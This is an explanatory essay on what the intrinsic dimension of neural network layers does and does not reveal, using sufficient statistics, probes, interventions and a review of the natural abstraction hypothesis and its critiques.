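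However, extra dimensions can hold useful information, because inferring the unknowns can take more values than there are unknowns. If the standard deviation of a normal distribution always equals its mean, there is only one unknown, but you still need both the sum and the sum of squares of the draws. The Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, is an extreme case. Even if only its centre is unknown, you need the full sorted list of draws to keep all the information about it. If a network is given 100 Cauchy draws, a layer with dimension 5 has therefore lost some of that information.

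In *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures*, Zelmer, Bulbul and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of Deep Sets on simulated catalogues of galaxy clusters. The comparable sample from the real survey has about 3,300 clusters, and the network receives eight numbers for each cluster. It reduces a catalogue to seven numbers, one for each parameter being estimated. They note that a summary could instead come from an earlier layer with more units, which would be less restrictive. The seven-number summary can't have a dimension above 7, but the researchers set that limit when they designed the network, so it isn't something the network discovered.

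### What follows from the dimension alone

If you know that a layer has a true dimension of $d$, you can draw these conclusions:

- No Lipschitz readout can exactly recover more than $d$ independent continuous variables from the layer.
- If a Lipschitz readout does recover $k$ such variables, then $d$ is at least $k$. A successful probe can therefore show that a dimension estimate is too low.
- If the next layer has a lower dimension, no Lipschitz map can reconstruct this layer from it exactly.

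A low estimate suggests only that few variables have a large effect on the distances between activation vectors. The network may still use others that have a small effect. For example, if changes in the variance move the activation vectors only a ten-thousandth as far as changes in the mean, an estimate from 1,000 sets would be near 1, as with the thin sheet, although a probe could in principle still recover both the mean and the variance.

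### Which variables does the layer keep, and are they enough?

To find out which variables a layer keeps, you can fit probes for several candidates, such as the sample mean, the variance, the first draw and the largest draw. The candidates should include some that the network's task doesn't require, because a flexible probe may recover almost any variable.

Zhang and colleagues did this for hidden Markov processes, where the sufficient statistic is the belief state. A probe recovered the belief state with 91% accuracy, compared with 60% for the hidden state on the single most likely path through the whole sequence. But part of this gap arises because the second target depends on tokens that the network had not yet received. With one more token, the gap narrowed to 87% for the updated belief state and 81% for the state on the most likely path.

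Another method is to change the input while keeping the sufficient statistic fixed. For example, you can replace the draws 1, 5 and 6 with 2, 3 and 7, which have the same mean and variance. If the layer depends only on the sufficient statistic, its activation vector will stay the same, so any change shows that the layer has kept other information. You can run a similar test on images, for example by changing only the brightness.

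The variables a network keeps can also depend on how much training data it has. According to *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024), the best code for learning from a few examples leaves out the less informative variables. The best code includes them only when there are enough examples to learn how to use them, so its dimension grows with the amount of data. A low value may therefore mean that the network had too little data to use some relevant variables.

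Whether the variables are sufficient is a separate question. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown mean and variance, $X$ for the draws and $A$ for the activation vector. The information about $\theta$ that the layer has lost is

$$I(\theta;X) - I(\theta;A) = E\big[\log p(\theta\mid X) - \log p(\theta\mid A)\big]$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $E$ is the average over sets. The loss is zero exactly when $A$ is sufficient. For a layer that keeps two of the 100 draws, it is about 2.8 bits if the variance is known and the range of possible means is very wide.

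You can calculate $p(\theta\mid X)$ exactly for normal draws, but not for photographs or text. For those, you would have to train one predictor on the raw input and another on the activations. If the one trained on the raw input does clearly better on new data, the layer is not sufficient. If they do equally well, the layer may be sufficient, or both predictors may have missed the same information.

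### Can a linear probe read the variables, and does the network use them?

A layer can have dimension 2 and contain everything you need, yet a linear probe may fail. Suppose that the layer contains the average of the draws, $m_1$, and the average of their squares, $m_2$. The variance is

$$s^2 = m_2 - m_1^2$$

which is not a linear function of $m_1$ and $m_2$. If the means range evenly from −10 to 10 and the variances from 0.5 to 2, a linear probe would explain only about 0.02% of the differences in variance between sets. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the formula. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they probed for the mean and variance of the correct answer's probability distribution. A linear probe was less accurate for some of these quantities, and adding a hidden layer helped. To settle the question, fit both kinds of probe and compare them on new inputs.

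A probe can recover a variable perfectly even if the network doesn't use it. Zhang and colleagues point out that their transformer could do well at its training task by predicting the average of the draws so far, which doesn't require the variance. The variance was still in the activations, but they did not test whether it affected the output.

An intervention could test this by replacing the activation vector for one set with the vector for another set that has the same mean but a different variance. If the network outputs a whole distribution for the next draw, that distribution should become wider or narrower. The swap also keeps the activations within the cloud, which mattered in Goodfire's experiment with the simulated car.

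If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use another copy of the variable, perhaps in a different layer. You would then need to change all the copies together.

### Do two networks with the same dimension share the same variables?

Two layers can both have dimension 2 even if one network keeps the sample mean and variance and the other keeps the first two draws. You can't calculate either pair from the other. To compare two networks, you can give them the same inputs and fit a flexible map from the first network's activations to the second's, then another in the opposite direction. If both maps work on new inputs, the layers contain much the same information. If only one works, the layer it maps from contains more information than the other.

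Networks trained on the same data also don't always learn the same summary statistic. Xu and colleagues trained several architectures to find the largest difference in value between any two treasures in a set. A plain network, which receives all the objects as one long list, fitted the training examples perfectly but did poorly on new ones. Deep Sets and graph neural networks, which combine information from pairs of objects, did well on both. The plain network could in principle compute the same function as a graph neural network, so the architectures differ in how easily they learn it. Two networks with the same training accuracy may therefore have learned different things, and in this case testing them on new examples would be simpler and more informative than measuring their dimensions.

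### Why dimension doesn't count features

Only continuous variables add to the dimension, so a network can distinguish hundreds of cases without raising it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues' transformer received points scattered evenly inside one of 784 possible rectangles, whose corners lie on a grid. For a given number of points, all you can infer about the rectangle depends on the smallest allowed rectangle that contains them all. The ideal summary therefore has only 784 possible values, and a finite set of values has dimension 0. When the allowed rectangles were evenly spaced, a probe identified the right one with 87% accuracy after 20 points and 99.5% after 50.

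In *Towards a Neural Statistician* (2016), a network learned to summarise sets of 200 draws with three numbers. Each set came from one of four types of distribution. The summaries clustered by type, and within each cluster the mean and variance changed along perpendicular directions. If the clusters are well separated, an ideal nearest-neighbour estimate of the summaries' intrinsic dimension would be about 2, one each for the mean and variance. The type of distribution, which is discrete, would not affect the estimate.

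Continuous features can also outnumber the dimensions. Interpretability researchers often describe an activation vector as the sum of the few features active for that input, each with its own direction. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and exactly five are active at a time, with strengths that vary independently. For any given five, the activation vectors fill a flat, five-dimensional piece of the space. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose the five, but a finite collection of five-dimensional pieces still has dimension 5. The linear dimension, however, could be close to 1,000 in a layer with at least 1,000 units.

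The dimension here is the number of features active at once, not the number the layer can represent. An estimator might not recover this number. With 10,000 inputs and equally common features, almost certainly no two inputs have the same five active features, and a typical input shares two or more with only about two others. Its nearest neighbours are on different pieces, so the estimate mostly reflects how the pieces are arranged and could be far above 5.

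### Do 1,000 classes need ten dimensions?

To explain output dimensions of around ten, Ansuini and colleagues use a formula that relates the number of classes a network can recognise, $N_c$, to the dimension of its output layer, $d$:

$$N_c \le 2^d$$

The formula assumes that each class has its own combination of $d$ yes-or-no values, like the corners of a cube.

But a classifier doesn't need such a code. It can separate 1,000 classes with a single activation $a$. Suppose that the network gives images of class 1 an activation near 1, images of class 2 an activation near 2, and so on. Classifiers usually compute a score for each class from a linear formula and choose the class with the highest score. Let the score for class $k$ be

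$$s_k = k\,a - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

This score is highest for the whole number closest to $a$. If $a$ is 3.4, class 3 scores 5.7 and class 4 scores 5.6, so the classifier chooses class 3. The activations lie on a line, so their dimension is at most 1, and it would be 0 if all images of a class gave exactly the same activation.

This code would be fragile if the line were straight, because neighbouring classes on a straight line of length 1 are only about 0.001 apart, while the corners of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are at least 1 apart. But in a layer with 1,000 units, the line can be a curve that passes through a point at distance 1 along each axis in turn. If each class has one of these points, any two classes are about 1.41 apart. The curve still has intrinsic dimension 1, and the separation comes from its high linear dimension.

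The number of classes therefore sets no lower limit on the intrinsic dimension, and the match with the estimates may be a coincidence. You could test this by training the same architecture to recognise 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. If the formula holds, the output dimension should be about 3.3, 6.6 and 10, respectively.

### Comparisons that separate learning from simple data

A low dimension is evidence of learning only if you have ruled out simpler explanations. Three comparisons help with this, each made with the same estimator and the same number of points.

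- **The input's own dimension.** In the normal example, the inputs have dimension 100, so a layer with dimension 2 must have discarded a great deal. If the inputs are pictures of one rotating arrow, they have dimension 1 already, and a layer with dimension 1 need not have discarded anything.
- **An untrained network with the same architecture.** This shows whether the design alone produces a low value, as it does when Deep Sets adds up only two numbers per draw.
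- **Shuffled data.** Mix the draws from different sets, so that those in a new set no longer share a mean and variance, and run the new sets through the trained network. If the estimate is still 2, the layer probably reduces any 100 numbers to two. If it jumps to 20, the layer keeps much more, and the earlier estimate was low because the original sets differed mainly in two ways.

The result of shuffling can be harder to interpret in other settings, such as language models, where it lowered the estimate for last tokens. Researchers would then do well to use probes to check what information has disappeared.

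### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If different networks do learn the same summary statistics, the reason may lie in the world they learn from. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described a version of this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it usually fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, you can predict how a gas will affect its surroundings from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing the position of every molecule. Wentworth also proposes that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many different learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. If so, AI systems would share many of our concepts, which would make them easier to understand and to align with human values.

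Wentworth first tested the idea on a simulated graph of 50,000 variables, each linked to a few nearby ones. Every variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. Wentworth picked two distant groups of variables, $X$ and $Y$, with 109 and 129 members, and calculated the matrix of covariances between them, $\Sigma_{YX}$. Because the system is linear and the noise is normal, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is

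$$E[Y\mid X] = \Sigma_{YX}\,\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,X$$

when all the variables have mean zero. The uncertainty that remains is the same for every $X$, so this prediction is a sufficient statistic for $Y$. The number of independent values in it is the rank of $\Sigma_{YX}$. In the experiment, the rank was at most 7 and probably about 3, since rounding errors can make a zero look like a small positive number.

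Wentworth then replaced $Y$ with a third group of variables. The summary of $X$ was again small, and its two main directions were almost identical to those for $Y$, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging $X$ increased the number of variables on its boundary but not the size of the summary.

This is a clear demonstration in one kind of system, but the results depend on how the variables are linked. When Wentworth linked them at random regardless of distance, the summaries had about 10 or 12 dimensions and matched less reliably. Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear, but reported six months later, in an update also called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that this had failed. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until they erase most information about the distant future, and you can't tell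 from small regions which information will survive.

A low dimension in a network's activations would add only a little support for the hypothesis. If you trained several networks to predict $Y$ from $X$ in the simulated graph and found a hidden layer with dimension 3 in each, this would suggest that the networks had learned a summary as small as the calculated one, provided that the inputs and untrained networks had much higher dimensions. You would still need probes to check that it was the same summary, and comparisons between the networks to check that they shared it. A higher dimension would not refute the hypothesis, because a network can keep the summary along with other details. A true dimension below 3 would be more informative, because it would show that no Lipschitz readout could recover the whole summary exactly from that layer.

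### What the hypothesis leaves unproved

Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed the mathematical work behind the hypothesis and concluded that it doesn't establish the main claims. Wentworth had described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as "basically proven", but the theorems don't address the dimension of the summaries, and he later agreed that his description was too strong. Lang and colleagues think that the world does have good low-dimensional summaries, but they base this on intuition and examples.

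They also object that the theorems cover what information a system has, but not how the system encodes it. For example, encryption can preserve all the information in a message while making it practically impossible to read. Two networks could have the same information about the world in forms that neither could translate. The intrinsic dimension does depend on the encoding to some extent. Combining two numbers into one by alternating their digits preserves the information but reduces the dimension from 2 to 1. But the intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether a translation between two networks would be easy to find.

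They also object that the summary depends on how you divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. You can infer from either particle's position which side the other is on, so the two positions share information. If you describe the same system by the particles' average position and the distance between them, these two variables may share none. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory gives no general rule for choosing one. The intrinsic dimension is the same for both, so it can't help you choose between them.

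Evidence on whether networks learn the same features was mixed at the time. Lang and colleagues cite studies in which image networks learned similar features and classified examples in a similar order. They also cite a 2023 study in which networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations even with the same architecture and order of training data. More broadly, they complained that almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis.

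More recently, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) made the conditions for sharing variables precise. It considers two observers who make the same predictions about some data, which is divided into two parts, but who may explain them with different internal variables. An internal variable is a mediator if it accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that they are independent once you know it. A variable is redundant if you can calculate it from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that every mediator determines every redundant variable. This is because anything you can calculate from either part alone must be something the parts have in common, and the mediator accounts for all of that.

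In the normal example, you can split a set of 100 draws into two halves. The halves are independent given the true mean and variance, so the true mean and variance are a mediator. The sample mean is approximately redundant if you round it coarsely enough that both halves usually give the same value. An observer whose internal variables account for the dependence between the halves must therefore have enough information to work out this rounded mean, at least approximately. The first draw is not redundant, because you can't calculate it from the half that doesn't contain it, so an observer need not have kept it.

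Wentworth and Lorell call a variable natural if it is both a mediator and redundant. They show that an observer can be sure its mediator is a function of another observer's mediator only if its own is natural. The other observer might use either half of the data as its mediator, so the first observer's mediator must be recoverable from each half alone.

None of these conditions involves dimension. Unless a biased coin is nearly fair, the side it favours is almost redundant between two long runs of flips, because either run is almost always enough to identify it. Any observer who can explain what the runs have in common therefore has enough information to work out the favoured side. But the favoured side has only two possible values, so it would add nothing to the dimension of a network's activity.
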